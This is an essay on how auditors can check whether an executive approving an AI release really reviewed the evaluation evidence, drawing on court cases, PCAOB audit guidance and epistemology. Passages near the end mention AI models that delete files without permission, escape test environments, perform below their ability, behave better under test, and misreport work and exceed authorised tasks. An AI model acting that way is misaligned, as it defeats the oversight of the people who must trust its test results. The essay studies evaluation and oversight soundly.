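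The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held that the Secretary's account of his procedure wasn't conclusive, since otherwise an official could satisfy the law "by mere assertion". It also held, according to the U.S. Supreme Court syllabus, that the order was invalid if an assistant had considered the evidence and the Secretary hadn't. Subordinates could take and sift testimony, but the person who decided had to consider what they produced. If the law allowed the Secretary to hand the whole task to an assistant, which the Court left open, the assistant would have to make the order too. A company could likewise require a deputy who does all the reading to make the sign-off decision.

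When the case returned to the lower court, the Secretary answered written questions, and he and several of his assistants testified. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's account in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), he said he had dipped into the bulky record, taken the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument home to read, and discussed the proposed findings with his officials. This is fairly typical behaviour for an executive. The Court held the order void because the agencies hadn't had a fair hearing. It declined to examine how thoroughly he had studied the evidence, so the case doesn't settle whether dipping into the record was enough.

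The dispute reached the Court again in 1941, as *United States v. Morgan*. By then, lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Court said they should never have been allowed to, just as they couldn't question a judge about how he reached a decision. An official still had to consider the evidence, but the people affected generally couldn't ask him whether he had.

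*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allowed courts to question officials about their decisions in some circumstances. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis without making formal findings. The Supreme Court required judges to review the decision on the record before him at the time, and it rejected explanations that officials had written later for the lawsuit. If the record didn't explain the decision, the lower court could require the officials to testify. If an official had made formal findings at the time, however, a challenger would need a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning him about his thinking.

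These limits exist largely because courts are wary of interfering with another branch of government. An auditor working for a company's board doesn't have that reason for restraint and can ask the approver how she decided. The preference for records made at the time is still worth keeping, because an approver who has spent six months defending a release may sincerely remember reading more than she did.

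### Forty-three minutes in Brisbane

The minister largely created the time pressure in *Carrascalao*. At 4.15 pm on 14 December 2016, the Federal Court set aside the immigration minister's decisions to cancel the visas of two long-term residents, Mr Carrascalao and Mr Taulahi, and ordered the government to release them from detention immediately. The minister's department had expected to lose and had prepared to give him new papers that evening, so that he could cancel the visas again before the men got out.

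The department emailed the papers to the minister's Brisbane office at 7.37 and 7.43 pm. There were about 370 pages on Carrascalao and 330 on Taulahi. At 7.49 one of his staff texted a departmental official, "I should have it sorted in 40 min". The minister cancelled Taulahi's visa at 8.18 and Carrascalao's at 8.25.

Both men went back to court. The Federal Court of Australia allowed five minutes for staff to print and collate each bundle, which left the minister at most 43 minutes for the two cases. If he had finished with Taulahi before turning back to Carrascalao, he had at most 30 minutes for Taulahi and 13 for Carrascalao. The legal test was whether he had engaged in an "active intellectual process" on the merits of each case. The court concluded that he hadn't had enough time for that, however he divided the 43 minutes.

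The page count alone doesn't establish this. The department's two submissions directed the minister to the attachments and asked him to consider all of the material before deciding. A brisk reader could finish the submissions and the two draft statements of reasons, 41 pages in total, in 43 minutes, but that excludes the attachments. The minister also had to choose between several outcomes for each man, with serious consequences for their families. Neither man had a legal right to be heard before the decision, which the judges thought made care more important.

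The two statements of reasons the minister signed also counted against him. He had signed both exactly as the department drafted them, and in them he repeatedly claimed to have "considered", "noted" or "accepted" particular matters. The judges reasoned that forming so many separate views would take a considerable time. They allowed that he might sincerely have believed he had given everything full consideration, but they didn't think his belief settled whether he had.

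Neither the minister nor his chief of staff gave evidence. Under an Australian rule named after the case *Jones v Dunkel*, a court may draw an inference more confidently when a party fails, without explanation, to call a witness who could have contradicted it. The judges had already reached their conclusion from the timings and the documents, and they applied the rule without treating the minister's silence as proof in itself.

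The judges rejected a narrower argument from Carrascalao's lawyers, that the minister had ignored some short letters his solicitor sent that afternoon. The minister could have properly considered a few pages, or an adequate summary of them, even though he couldn't have considered the whole bundle. Donnelly (2018), in *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits*, criticises the judgment in two respects but agrees that the minister hadn't engaged with the cases as a whole. An auditor can likewise use a short review window to show that an approver didn't review the whole packet, but not to show which document she missed.

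### How later cases used the argument

In *Burgess* (2018), a judge found that the minister had spent at most 15 minutes on the papers before cancelling a visa, and that this was too little. The 2019 *Chetcuti* case was harder because nobody knew when the minister had started reading. At 9.16 am on 14 August 2017, an official reported that about 130 pages on Chetcuti's case were on the minister's desk. At 10.14 the minister's office learned that a court had quashed an earlier cancellation of Chetcuti's visa. At 10.25 the minister cancelled it again.

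The minister's lawyers accepted that 11 minutes would have been too short. They argued that he could have begun at 9.16, while he waited for news from the court, and the first judge agreed this was possible. On appeal, two of the three judges found it more likely that he had begun after 10.14, when a legal officer emailed that the minister was "now able to consider the submission". The department's submission also recorded an agreement with his office that he would consider it after the court case ended.

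A mistake in the minister's signed statement influenced the majority most. The statement said he had considered all the information provided "by, or on behalf of" Chetcuti, but nobody had provided any for this decision, because Chetcuti didn't know it was coming. The majority thought a minister who had given the papers enough time would probably have noticed. They also drew an inference from the minister's failure to call as a witness the liaison officer in his office, who could probably have told them when he started on the papers.

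Justice O'Callaghan dissented. He thought it likely that a minister who knew the court was about to quash his decision would use the wait to read the new papers. In his view, the court could not infer from an undeleted stock phrase how long the minister had spent on them. The dissent is persuasive about the phrase alone, since busy people leave standard wording in documents they have read. An auditor should probably give a mistake like this much more weight if it concerns something central to the packet, such as the name of the model or the result of the main test.

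On 2 July 2019, the day the appeal court gave judgment, another minister cancelled Chetcuti's visa again. This time the decision record gave a starting time, 1 pm the previous day, and the evidence indicated that the minister had spent about an hour. Chetcuti argued that an hour was too short and that the minister's reasons contained mistakes. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2020), the judge found that Chetcuti hadn't shown that the minister failed to consider the case properly. Chetcuti appealed on other grounds and lost, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2021).

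The courts asked how much time the particular papers required, so 43 minutes is not always too little, nor an hour always enough. They also wanted clear evidence before finding against a minister. Citing *Carrascalao* does not guarantee success. AUSPUBLAW's *The Deportation of an Aboriginal Man Frustrated* (2019) describes how a judge drew on that case and dismissed a Mr Hands's claim that an assistant minister had given his representations no real consideration. But on appeal in *Hands*, the judges held that a sweeping statement that something was considered does not protect a decision from scrutiny. The Federal Court of Australia repeated this point in Chetcuti's 2019 case.

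### From a short time to no review

The argument in these cases can be set out in steps, and an auditor can check each one.

1. The approver had no access to the evidence before a certain time.
2. She had committed herself to a decision by a certain later time.
3. Anybody would have needed longer than that to consider this evidence properly.
4. She hadn't learned what was in it some other way.
5. So she didn't review it.

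Most of the objections concern the first and fourth steps. In *Chetcuti*, the two sides disputed when the minister began reading, and the same doubt arises whenever staff circulate a draft packet before the final one. In *Carrascalao*, an official had told colleagues that afternoon not to show the minister drafts or discuss them with him, which was evidence against an early start. Without such evidence, the review window starts when the approver could first have seen a draft.

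An approver may also say that she already knew the subject. The *Carrascalao* judges accepted that this was relevant, since the minister had cancelled the same two visas before. But seven or eight months had passed, and he offered no evidence of what he remembered. The case had also changed, because he no longer relied on secret information he had used the first time, and Carrascalao's solicitor had sent new material. Similarly, a vice-president who approved the previous version of a coding assistant will know the tests but not the new results. Her familiarity shortens the time she needs, and the auditor can use a list of what changed to estimate by how much.

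A good oral briefing can replace most of the reading, but only if it took place and covered the evidence. In a 1996 case over Aboriginal heritage, an adviser had read the public's submissions on the minister's behalf, but there was no sign that the two had discussed them. The judges agreed that the minister hadn't considered the submissions. If an approver relies on a briefing, the people who gave it should be able to describe separately what they told her, especially which bad results they mentioned.

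Skilled skimming challenges the third step. An executive who has seen thirty safety reports knows where to find the results and which pages are padding. It is fairer to compare her time with that of another practised reader looking for the same things than with the time needed to read every word. In the 2019 *Chetcuti* case, the first judge needed more than 20 minutes for one 46-page attachment. At his pace the whole bundle would have taken nearly an hour, so the 11 minutes look far too short even for someone who reads three times as fast. Skimming is also meant to find whatever is unusual, so an approver's claim to have skimmed expertly is hard to believe if she missed a failed test on the first page of results.

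If the time available for review before sign-off was short enough, it can show that the approver didn't review the evidence, but a long period shows only that she had time to.

### A working definition

In an audit, an approver counts as having reviewed the evidence if she learned the main results and their known weaknesses before committing to the release, and considered them while she was still willing to refuse it. She must have known them in enough detail to recognise a result that should stop the release.

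The definition lets the approver learn the results by any method, such as reading the full reports, reading an accurate summary or spending two hours with the evaluators. She must do this before she commits to a decision, even if she signs later. Being told only that her experts recommend release isn't enough, because she couldn't recognise a bad result from that. On a committee, every voting member has to meet the definition, but members can learn about the parts they didn't read from those who did.

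The last clause is the hardest to check, because approving a release with good results doesn't show whether the approver would have refused one with bad results. An auditor can look for evidence of that willingness in her questions, any conditions she attached, and her decisions on other releases that had bad results. If there is none and she had plenty of time to review the packet, the right finding may be that there is no evidence either way, which is different from a finding that she didn't review it.

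## How auditors test whether the review took place

Records of a sign-off can be plentiful even when the approver did not review the evidence, and sparse when they did. Financial auditors face the same problem when a company relies on managers to catch errors in its accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator that inspects audit firms, has often found that the firms test such reviews badly. The most useful guidance is the PCAOB's Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11, *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013), which warns that verifying a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" about whether the review works.

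The alert gives the staff's views and isn't a rule. It is 13 years old, but the PCAOB's *Staff Guidance* page still lists it, and inspectors still apply the standard it explains. That standard is Auditing Standard No. 5 in the alert and AS 2201 in the board's 2026 inspection reports, but its title is the same. In those reports, inspectors cite paragraphs 42 and 44, on testing design and operation, as the alert does.

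Under the standard, someone has to test the review itself, because an auditor can't infer that a review works just because nobody has found an error in the accounts.

### Testing the design and the operation

An auditor first checks whether the review is designed to catch an error large enough to matter. Under the alert, that depends on which risk the review addresses, who does it and how often, what information they use, how they follow up anything unusual, and how small an error the review could detect (its precision). A manager who compares revenue product by product will notice errors that are hidden in the company's total, and one who investigates small differences will catch more errors than one who investigates only large ones.

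The figure an approver sees can easily be too coarse. Suppose testers give the coding assistant 1,000 tasks and it completes 980 safely, so the vice-president sees a pass rate of 98 per cent. But only 50 of the tasks involved backups, and all 20 failures were among them, so the assistant mishandled 40 per cent of the backup tasks. If company rules require her to review only the overall score, the review fails on design however carefully she does it.

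To test how a review operated, the auditor picks particular occasions and looks for evidence of what the reviewer did. The auditor checks which differences she noticed, how she investigated them, whether she reached a sensible conclusion, and whether anyone then fixed what was wrong.

The auditor also has to test the reports that the reviewer relied on. In a company's accounts, this includes the query that extracted the figures. In an AI release, it includes the script that turned thousands of transcripts into a score. Suppose the assistant deleted files without permission in 16 of 500 runs, and 100 of the other runs crashed before it could do anything. If the script counts crashes as passes, the failure rate is 3.2 per cent. If it leaves them out, the rate is 4 per cent. A vice-president who had set the limit at 3.5 per cent would approve the release on the first figure and refuse it on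 the second. If the packet contained only the first figure, she couldn't have discovered how the crashes were counted by reading it more carefully.

### From branch expenses to an AI release

The alert includes a worked example about a company with four similar branches. Every month, each branch's controller (its senior accountant) compares expenses such as salaries and utilities with last year's figures and with the forecast. The controller investigates any difference above a threshold set by the chief financial officer (CFO). They then discuss the results so that the CFO understands the large differences and can decide whether to correct the accounts.

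The auditor first judges whether these comparisons, at this threshold, could expose an error that mattered, and whether the people involved are competent to make them. For a selection of months, the auditor then repeats the analysis using the controller's information and compares the two lists of differences. The auditor also observes some meetings with the finance chief, or reads summaries of them, and checks what information the finance chief received and what action followed.

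Auditors can apply the same steps to the coding assistant's release, with the head of evaluations in the controller's role and the vice-president in the finance chief's.

1. Before testing starts, the vice-president agrees that the assistant may delete files without permission in at most 1 per cent of runs. The auditor checks the date of that agreement and asks why she chose 1 per cent. A limit that no plausible model could exceed would be useless.
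2. The head of evaluations compares the results with the limit and finds a rate of 4 per cent. The auditor recalculates the rate from the transcripts and lists everything over its limit before looking at the head's own list.
3. The head investigates and traces most of the deletions to a clean-up tool. The auditor reads some of the failed runs to see whether that explanation fits, and asks what caused the others.
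4. The head meets the vice-president. The auditor examines the slides and notes to find out whether she heard about the 4 per cent and about the deletions that nobody had explained.
5. The vice-president has the tool removed and orders a new test. The rate falls to 0.6 per cent and she approves the release. The auditor confirms that the new result arrived before the approval and that the released assistant doesn't include the tool.

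Someone who checked only for a signature would have skipped all five steps. But the comparison with branch expenses has limits, because salaries and utilities are fairly predictable. According to the alert, comparing figures with a forecast may not be precise enough for items that are harder to predict. A new model is much harder to predict, and its predecessor's score is a poor guide because the developer has spent months trying to make the new one behave differently. A model can therefore stay within every limit and still do something that nobody thought to set a limit for, so the auditor also asks what the approver did about surprises.

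Four branches produce 48 monthly reviews a year for an auditor to sample, while a company might release only two or three major models in that time. The alert also covers rare events, such as a takeover, and suggests testing the controls over them while auditing the transaction. Similarly, an auditor of an AI release will learn most by being there while the company prepares and approves it, and by examining the whole approval.

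### What inspectors find when they check auditors

Auditors often establish that a review happened without finding out what the reviewer did. In its report on KPMG, the PCAOB (2026) describes an industrial company that required changes to an IT system to be tested and approved before they went live. Few controls in ordinary accounting are closer to an AI deployment sign-off. KPMG selected the approval as a control to test, but it didn't evaluate what the approver did to check whether staff had tested the changes properly. Inspectors also found KPMG's testing of an automated control over purchases insufficient, because that control used data from the same system.

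KPMG made a different mistake at a financial company. The company's audit committee had approved a plan for an independent review of loan ratings, but the reviewers hadn't finished reviewing all the lending units it covered. KPMG failed to take this into account when it tested whether the review was working. Comparing the commissioning note with the final report would expose the same kind of gap in an AI release.

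In its report on EY, the PCAOB (2026) faulted three audits, two of them partly because EY hadn't evaluated what the company's reviewers did. One set of reviewers was supposed to check whether the budgets behind customer sales incentives were reasonable. The PCAOB (2026) found the same problem in two PwC audits, including one where managers had reviewed a forecast of revenue growth. Across the KPMG, EY and PwC reports, seven of the 17 audits with serious deficiencies had this problem. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) had already listed it among the common failings. The staff also describe auditors who tested a review without considering that the reviewer had incomplete information.

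The table also includes figures for BDO, a smaller firm, from the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection* (2026). An opinion is unsupported if the audit firm hadn't obtained enough evidence for it, even if the accounts were correct. The last three columns count audits in which the firm inadequately tested at least one control it had chosen to test, including automated controls.

| Audit firm | Audits inspected, 2025 | Unsupported opinions, 2025 | Inadequate control tests, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
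|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 64 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| EY | 64 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 2 |
| PwC | 64 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| BDO | 29 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 2 |

Inspectors found inadequate control tests in 31 of these four firms' audits in 2024 and in 10 in 2025, although they inspected almost the same number of audits each year. Better work may be part of the explanation. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that EY credits a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff. It also reports that 8 per cent of the four largest firms' inspected audits had unsupported opinions, down from 20 per cent a year earlier.

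*Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests that inspectors may have become more lenient after the government replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, but acknowledges that this is speculation. Inspectors also choose most audits because they look risky, and the mix changes from year to year. The individual cases are therefore more useful to an AI auditor than the trend in inspection results.

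### The packet and the access log

The auditor needs the packet exactly as it stood when the approver signed. A link in an old email may now open a newer version, but the document system's version history usually helps recover the signed version, as does any copy that staff sent as an attachment. The auditor can then establish what the approver could have learned from the packet. If it omitted a failed test, she didn't learn about the test there, though somebody may have told her. She could also have missed a test that was included, especially if staff put it in an appendix she had no permission to open.

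An access log typically records which account opened a file and when, and sometimes which pages were displayed. It can overstate an approver's review if she opened the file without reading it, or if her assistant opened it using her account. It can understate her review if she printed the packet, or downloaded it and read it offline. Before relying on a log, the auditor should open a test file at a known time, leave it on screen, print it, and see what the system records. This test also reveals clock differences. If the approval system uses California time and the access log uses London time, an approval can appear to come eight hours before the approver opened the packet.

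For the coding assistant, an auditor might compare the length of the packet with the time the vice-president had to read it. The packet contains 60,000 words. She opened it at 2.10 pm and approved the release 42 minutes later, at 2.52 pm. If she reads at about 238 words a minute, roughly the average for an adult reading English non-fiction, she could have read about 10,000 words in that time, or one sixth of the packet. Reading all of it would have taken her more than four hours.

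The estimate doesn't depend much on her exact speed. She would have needed to read about 1,430 words a minute, six times the average, to finish the packet in 42 minutes. If the log is reliable and she had no earlier copy, the auditor can write that she didn't read the whole packet before approving. The auditor can then ask, as the Australian judges did in *Carrascalao*, whether the time was long enough for this particular decision. Ten thousand words might cover the summary, the main results and the known weaknesses. The auditor can provisionally find that she read at most about a sixth of the packet, and that there is no evidence yet of whether she read the part that mattered.

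Then the auditor finds a 90-minute briefing in her calendar for the previous day. The head of evaluations went through the results tables with her, and the meeting notes show that she asked why there were so few tests on backups. She still read at most a sixth of the packet, but she may well have known the main results before she opened it and spent the 42 minutes checking that it matched what she had heard. The auditor should now write that she learned the results mainly from the briefing, and that the short reading time is no longer a reason to think she skipped the review.

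That revised finding holds only if the briefing covered the deletions and the results didn't change overnight. If testers reran the backup test after the briefing and put a worse result on page 140, the auditor has to ask whether the approver found page 140 in those 42 minutes.

### Questions asked, and a long record of none

Specific written questions from the approver are some of the best evidence of review. Someone who hasn't opened the packet could ask "Are we comfortable on cyber?", but "Why does the backup test have 50 runs when the others have 500?" almost certainly comes from someone who has looked at the results or talked to someone who has. The auditor then checks who wrote the question, whether it was answered before the approval, and whether the answer was true. If the approver asked a specific question and signed before getting a reply, they noticed a problem but didn't follow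 up on it.

An approver who never asks anything is harder to assess. Suppose the auditor studies several approvers who clearly review their packets and finds that they send a written query on about 30 per cent of them. The vice-president has approved 20 packets in a row without a query. If she reviews as they do, and whether she queries one packet has no bearing on the next, the chance of 20 approvals without a query is 0.7^20, or roughly one in 1,250.

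The figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If her packets are simpler than the others, and a real reviewer would query only 10 per cent of them, the chance rises to 12 per cent. Independence is also doubtful, because her deputy might settle every question with the testers before the packet reaches her. In that case, 20 silent approvals are no more surprising than one. Even if the assumptions hold, 0.0008 is the probability of so much silence from a reviewer like those in the comparison group, not the probability that she reviewed the packets.

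CLS Blue Sky Blog's analysis of the inspection results has the same limit. It calculates that chance alone would produce such a large improvement at the biggest firms about once in 14,000 times. This makes luck a poor explanation, but it doesn't show whether the audits improved or the inspectors became more lenient. Similarly, the vice-president's 20 silent approvals give the auditor good reason to ask how she deals with doubts and to look for phone calls and meetings with her deputy.

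With fewer decisions, the auditor may learn almost nothing from the arithmetic. For example, a company might have released eight models in two years without a delay. If a sound approval process delays one release in ten, eight releases will pass without a delay 43 per cent of the time. The auditor can't infer from this record that nobody has the power to delay a release.

### Hundreds of approvals in a morning

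Major releases are rare, but companies approve many small changes, such as updates to the filters on a model's answers. If an executive approves 300 of these updates between 9 a.m. and noon, she averages 36 seconds on each. She might have spent ten minutes on a difficult one and two seconds on each of several trivial ones, so auditors can't tell from the average how long she spent on any one update.

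The total is more useful. If a competent reader needs at least three minutes to understand an update, the approver could have properly reviewed at most 60 in three hours. She therefore approved at least 240 that morning without enough time to review them. The auditor can't identify which ones, but can still conclude that the company wasn't reviewing every update as its rules described.

The company might reply that software had already checked all 300 updates against fixed rules, and that the executive only confirmed the batch. This could be sensible for minor changes, but then the important decision was to adopt the software's rules, and the auditor should find out who approved those rules and on what evidence. Or the company might say that she reviewed the updates over a week and approved them all on Friday. Access logs for that week would support or undermine that claim.

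### Interviews and live meetings

The auditor should interview the approver and the evaluators separately and early, before they have much reason to compare memories. It helps to begin without documents and ask the approver what the worst result was, which part of the testing was weakest, and what would have made her refuse to sign off. If she reviewed the packet, she should be able to give rough answers, even if she gets a percentage wrong. The auditor then shows her the packet and asks her to find the result she described.

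An auditor can ask the approver about a figure that changed after the approval. Suppose the packet gave a deletion rate of 4 per cent and the system card, after a rerun, gave 3 per cent. An approver who remembers only the 3 per cent may have learned it from the system card. This is weak evidence at best, since a later figure can replace an earlier one in an honest person's memory. Auditors should also be somewhat cautious about accounts that match perfectly, because people who worked on a release together have probably talked about it since. Inspectors faulted KPMG for checking one point by inquiry alone, and an AI auditor similarly shouldn't base a finding only on what people remember.

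An auditor who watches a live approval meeting can see things no document shows, such as whether the approver interrupts, whether the evaluators volunteer bad news, and how people respond when somebody raises a doubt two days before launch. This method can't be used for a release that has already happened, and people behave better with an auditor in the room, so it helps to compare the meeting with unobserved ones. If the observed meeting lasted 95 minutes and produced 14 questions, while the previous six averaged 20 minutes and two questions, the participants were probably acting differently because the auditor was there, unless this release was much harder than the others. The real decision may also have been made informally before the meeting, so the auditor asks each participant privately when they first knew the outcome.

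### Repeating the review

In reperformance, the auditor independently reviews the same packet the approver had. The auditor then has to compare the problems each of them found, as in the branch example, and not only their verdicts. Most packets that reach an approver describe systems that are ready for release, so someone who approves everything unread will reach the same verdict as a careful auditor most of the time.

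Suppose the auditor's reader lists five oddities in the coding assistant's packet, including the small number of backup tests, and the vice-president's notes mention only the least important one. This suggests that she didn't look closely, but she may have noticed the others and resolved them by phone. The auditor should ask her about each one before drawing a conclusion. If the reader is a specialist in AI evaluations and the vice-president isn't, some of the difference will come from expertise rather than effort.

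Hindsight is a bigger danger, because a reader who knows that the assistant deleted a customer's backups will go straight to the backup tests and wonder how anybody could have missed how few there were. It is fairer to use readers who don't know what happened, and to give them only the information and time the approver had. Using two or three readers also shows how much careful people differ in what they notice. If only one of three spots the small number of backup tests, the vice-president's failure to mention it is weak evidence against her.

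Auditors can reperform the review to learn what a competent reviewer would have found, but the results can show that the approver carried out a review only if her own notes contain the same points.

### Packets with planted errors

An auditor can also test the approver on a practice packet that contains deliberate mistakes. The summary might give a failure rate of 0.4 per cent while the supporting table gives 4 per cent. The packet might describe tests on an earlier version of the assistant, or omit a test that the commissioning note required. Airports test security staff in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images the staff are watching.

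This procedure comes closest of all to showing whether bad evidence would change the approver's decision, because the auditor knows the right answer in advance, which is rarely the case with real packets. The planted mistakes should vary in difficulty, and some packets should contain none, because otherwise an approver who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

Small samples limit this test too. If an approver catches eight of ten planted errors, her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. She will probably also try harder than usual if she knows it is an exercise. The auditor could reduce that effect by getting her general consent and then mixing practice packets with real ones over several months. But planting errors in the packet for a real release is dangerous, since somebody could act on a false safety result or dismiss a true one as part of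 the test. A practice packet should describe an imaginary release. If it has to look real, somebody other than the approver must know it is an exercise and be able to stop any decision from taking effect.

Good performance in the exercise shows that the approver could have reviewed last month's packet and makes it easier to believe that she did, but it doesn't prove it. If she fails badly, the auditor should re-examine her earlier approvals.

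### Altered records

After an incident, people may be tempted to make the file look better. They might write minutes for a meeting where nobody took any, or add a page of concerns and backdate it to the week before the release. The PCAOB, which regulates auditors, has worried about auditors doing this too, and its guidance lists a 2016 alert on improper alteration of audit documentation.

The PCAOB has since cut the time an audit firm has to assemble its final file after issuing its report from 45 days to 14. It said one reason was to leave less opportunity for improper alteration. The new limit applies to the largest firms for financial years starting on or after 15 December 2024, and to the others a year later. Supervisors must also finish reviewing the audit work before the firm issues its report. An AI company could similarly freeze the packet at sign-off, close the rest of the file within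 two weeks, and label anything added later with its true date and author.

To detect backdating, an auditor looks for copies that the suspect couldn't have changed. If the approver emailed her notes to six people in May, at least one of them should still have the original. Backups may hold an earlier version, and the document system may record the file's creation date. A company can also store a hash of the packet with an outside timestamping service when the approver signs. If the current packet's hash doesn't match, somebody has changed the packet since then.

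The text of a note can show that it was written or edited after the date it carries. For example, a note dated 12 May that discusses a result the testers obtained on 15 May can't have its final wording from 12 May. The explanation may be innocent, because people often update notes without changing the date. Files are also sometimes late or incomplete. In the 2025 inspections, PCAOB staff found that KPMG had missed the deadline for assembling the file in one of 64 audits, and that EY had left relevant papers out of the final file in one of 64. The auditor should ask who made a change, when and why before calling it dishonest, and should still treat an honest note as evidence if it was written three weeks late.

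### Reviewing for the log

An approver who knows what the auditor checks can produce the expected traces without reviewing the evidence. She can leave the packet open on her screen for four hours while she answers email. If the auditor counts queries, the approver's assistant can send three with every packet, using a language model to write convincing ones. None of these records would be false, because the file was open and the questions were sent.

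The auditor can make a review harder to fake by judging the content of the traces rather than their number. The auditor can check whether any of the approver's questions depended on something deep in the packet, whether she followed up on evasive answers, and whether any of her last ten questions led to a new test or a change in the release. Varying the procedures between audits also helps, because an approver who expects the auditor to check the log may not have prepared for an interview about the worst result.

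Heavy monitoring can make even an honest approver's review worse. She may spend time writing notes for the auditor when she should be thinking about the release, or stop printing packets that she would have read better on paper. A lighter requirement is that the approver write a few sentences of her own before signing, giving the worst result, the main gap in the testing, and what would have made her refuse. Someone else could draft these sentences, so an auditor should occasionally ask her to explain them without looking at them.

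## What an approver without technical depth can judge

An approver can name the worst result in a packet, explain it from memory, and still have no idea whether the testers did their work well. She may be a lawyer or a general manager by training. A sceptic can turn this into an argument that her signature is worthless:

1. A sign-off adds assurance only if the person signing could detect inadequate evidence.
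2. A person without technical training couldn't detect it.
3. So that person's sign-off adds no assurance.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so anybody who wants to keep lay approvers has to find fault with one of them.

Requiring a signature can improve evidence that the signer can't assess, because an executive who will lose her job over a bad release has a reason to hire good evaluators and give them time. Evaluators may also prepare more carefully if they expect awkward questions, but this second effect probably wears off, because after ten releases they will have noticed that she can't tell a strong test from a weak one.

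The sceptic's argument is weakest at its second premise. Evidence can be inadequate in many ways, and the premise requires the lay approver to miss all of them. To use invented numbers, suppose that 10 of every 100 packets are inadequate, and that she catches three of these and wrongly rejects no sound ones. She approves 97 packets, of which seven are inadequate, so the inadequate share falls from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. An expert who caught eight would reduce it to about 2 per cent. A lay sign-off can therefore be useful, though much less useful than an expert's.

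The vice-president's review can also do harm. If testers relax because she will check their work, and 15 packets in 100 are now inadequate, she will miss ten or eleven of them at the same rate of detection, and the company will release more badly tested systems than it would have without her review.

### What takes expertise and what doesn't

How much a lay approver adds depends on which faults the packets contain. She can find some by comparing documents, although she may need help judging how serious they are.

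| Fault | What a lay approver can do | What she needs an expert to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A required test is missing | Compare the packet with the commissioning note | How much the missing test matters |
| Somebody moved the limit for an acceptable result | Compare it with the limit agreed before testing | Whether the new limit is defensible |
| Nobody answered a dissent | Look for a written reply to each objection | Whether the reply is right |
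| The tested version isn't the one for release | Compare the two lists of components | Whether the difference could change the results |
| The testers didn't draw out the model's full ability | Ask how long they tried and with what tools | Whether a better team would have got further |
| A null result means very little | Ask whether the test has ever caught a model known to have the ability | Whether that model is a fair comparison |

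In the last two rows, the approver can ask a sensible question but can't do much with the answer. A null result means that testers looked for a dangerous ability and didn't find it. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have given it poor tools or too few attempts, or the model may have performed below its ability. Suppose the coding assistant has a 1 per cent chance of escaping its test environment on each attempt, and the testers let it try 50 times. They will see no escapes about 60 per cent of the time (0.99^50). A lay approver can ask how often the test would miss an ability that rare, but she can't tell whether better instructions would have produced ten escapes in those 50 attempts.

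This makes good results harder for her to judge than bad ones. If the assistant deletes a customer's backups during a weak test, it can delete backups, and she can refuse the release without knowing that the test was weak. (The scoring might be wrong, but someone can check that by reading the transcript.) If it deletes nothing, she needs to know how hard the testers tried to make it do so. Most packets that reach an approver contain mainly good results.

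Tests showing that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work and exceeded its authorised tasks led OpenAI to shelve the model. An approver with no technical training could have understood that this behaviour was bad. She could also have asked how often it happened, whether the company had set a limit before testing, how the previous model had done, and whether the results came from the version proposed for release.

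A lay approver couldn't judge whether the tests would catch most cases of the model misreporting its work, or whether the model behaved better when a task looked like a test. Those questions become pressing if the developer retrains the model and the new tests find little misreporting. The retraining may have removed the tendency, or it may have taught the model to avoid misreporting only in situations that resemble the tests, and the approver would see the same low number either way.

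An approver without expertise in evaluation can also judge whether a known risk is worth taking. Every release requires this judgement, and the people who measured the risk have no special authority over how much of it customers should bear.

### Relying on people who know more

A lay approver has to take the experts' word for anything the approver cannot judge. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that this can be rational, because a person can have good reasons to believe a claim by having good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it.

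Suppose the claim is that the assistant won't delete backups. The vice-president couldn't have run the tests herself and may not fully understand the report. She can still believe the claim rationally if she has good reason to think that the head of evaluations carried out a proper inquiry. But Hardwig adds that her reasons aren't evidence about the assistant. Learning that the head has evidence doesn't strengthen the case for the assistant's safety, so a chain of people trusting each other has to end with someone who has the evidence.

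When the vice-president relies on the head of evaluations, her signature under his adds nothing to what the company knows about the assistant. It can give the company more reason to trust him, but only if she checked whether he had done the work.

Hardwig also argues that a layperson who accepts that somebody is an expert can't rationally refuse to defer to that person, which approvers may find uncomfortable. In his view, the layperson can raise an objection, but only people with the relevant training can tell whether it is good, and she may have to accept that it isn't even if it still seems good to her.

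Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts is about what to believe, but an approver decides what to do. She can accept every finding in the report and still refuse the release because the remaining risk is too high. When experts disagree and she can't rank them, Hardwig advises suspending belief if possible, and an approver who does that has no basis yet for releasing the model.

He also allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or has given in to pressure from colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument without trusting the person making it. For a lay approver in the week before a launch, asking what pressure the evaluators are under may be more useful than asking about their methods.

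### Choosing between experts

Hardwig says little about how to tell which expert deserves trust. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examined how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. An approver would face this choice if the head of evaluations recommended releasing the coding assistant and a security engineer objected. Goldman discussed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

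The vice-president can listen to the engineer and the head argue. Much of what they say will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning she can't check it from her own knowledge. But she may notice that the engineer answered each of the head's points, while the head never explained why there were so few backup tests. Goldman thinks a novice can reasonably take this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He is much more doubtful about quick and fluent replies, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them too. People who present to executives every week also get a lot of practice at giving such replies.

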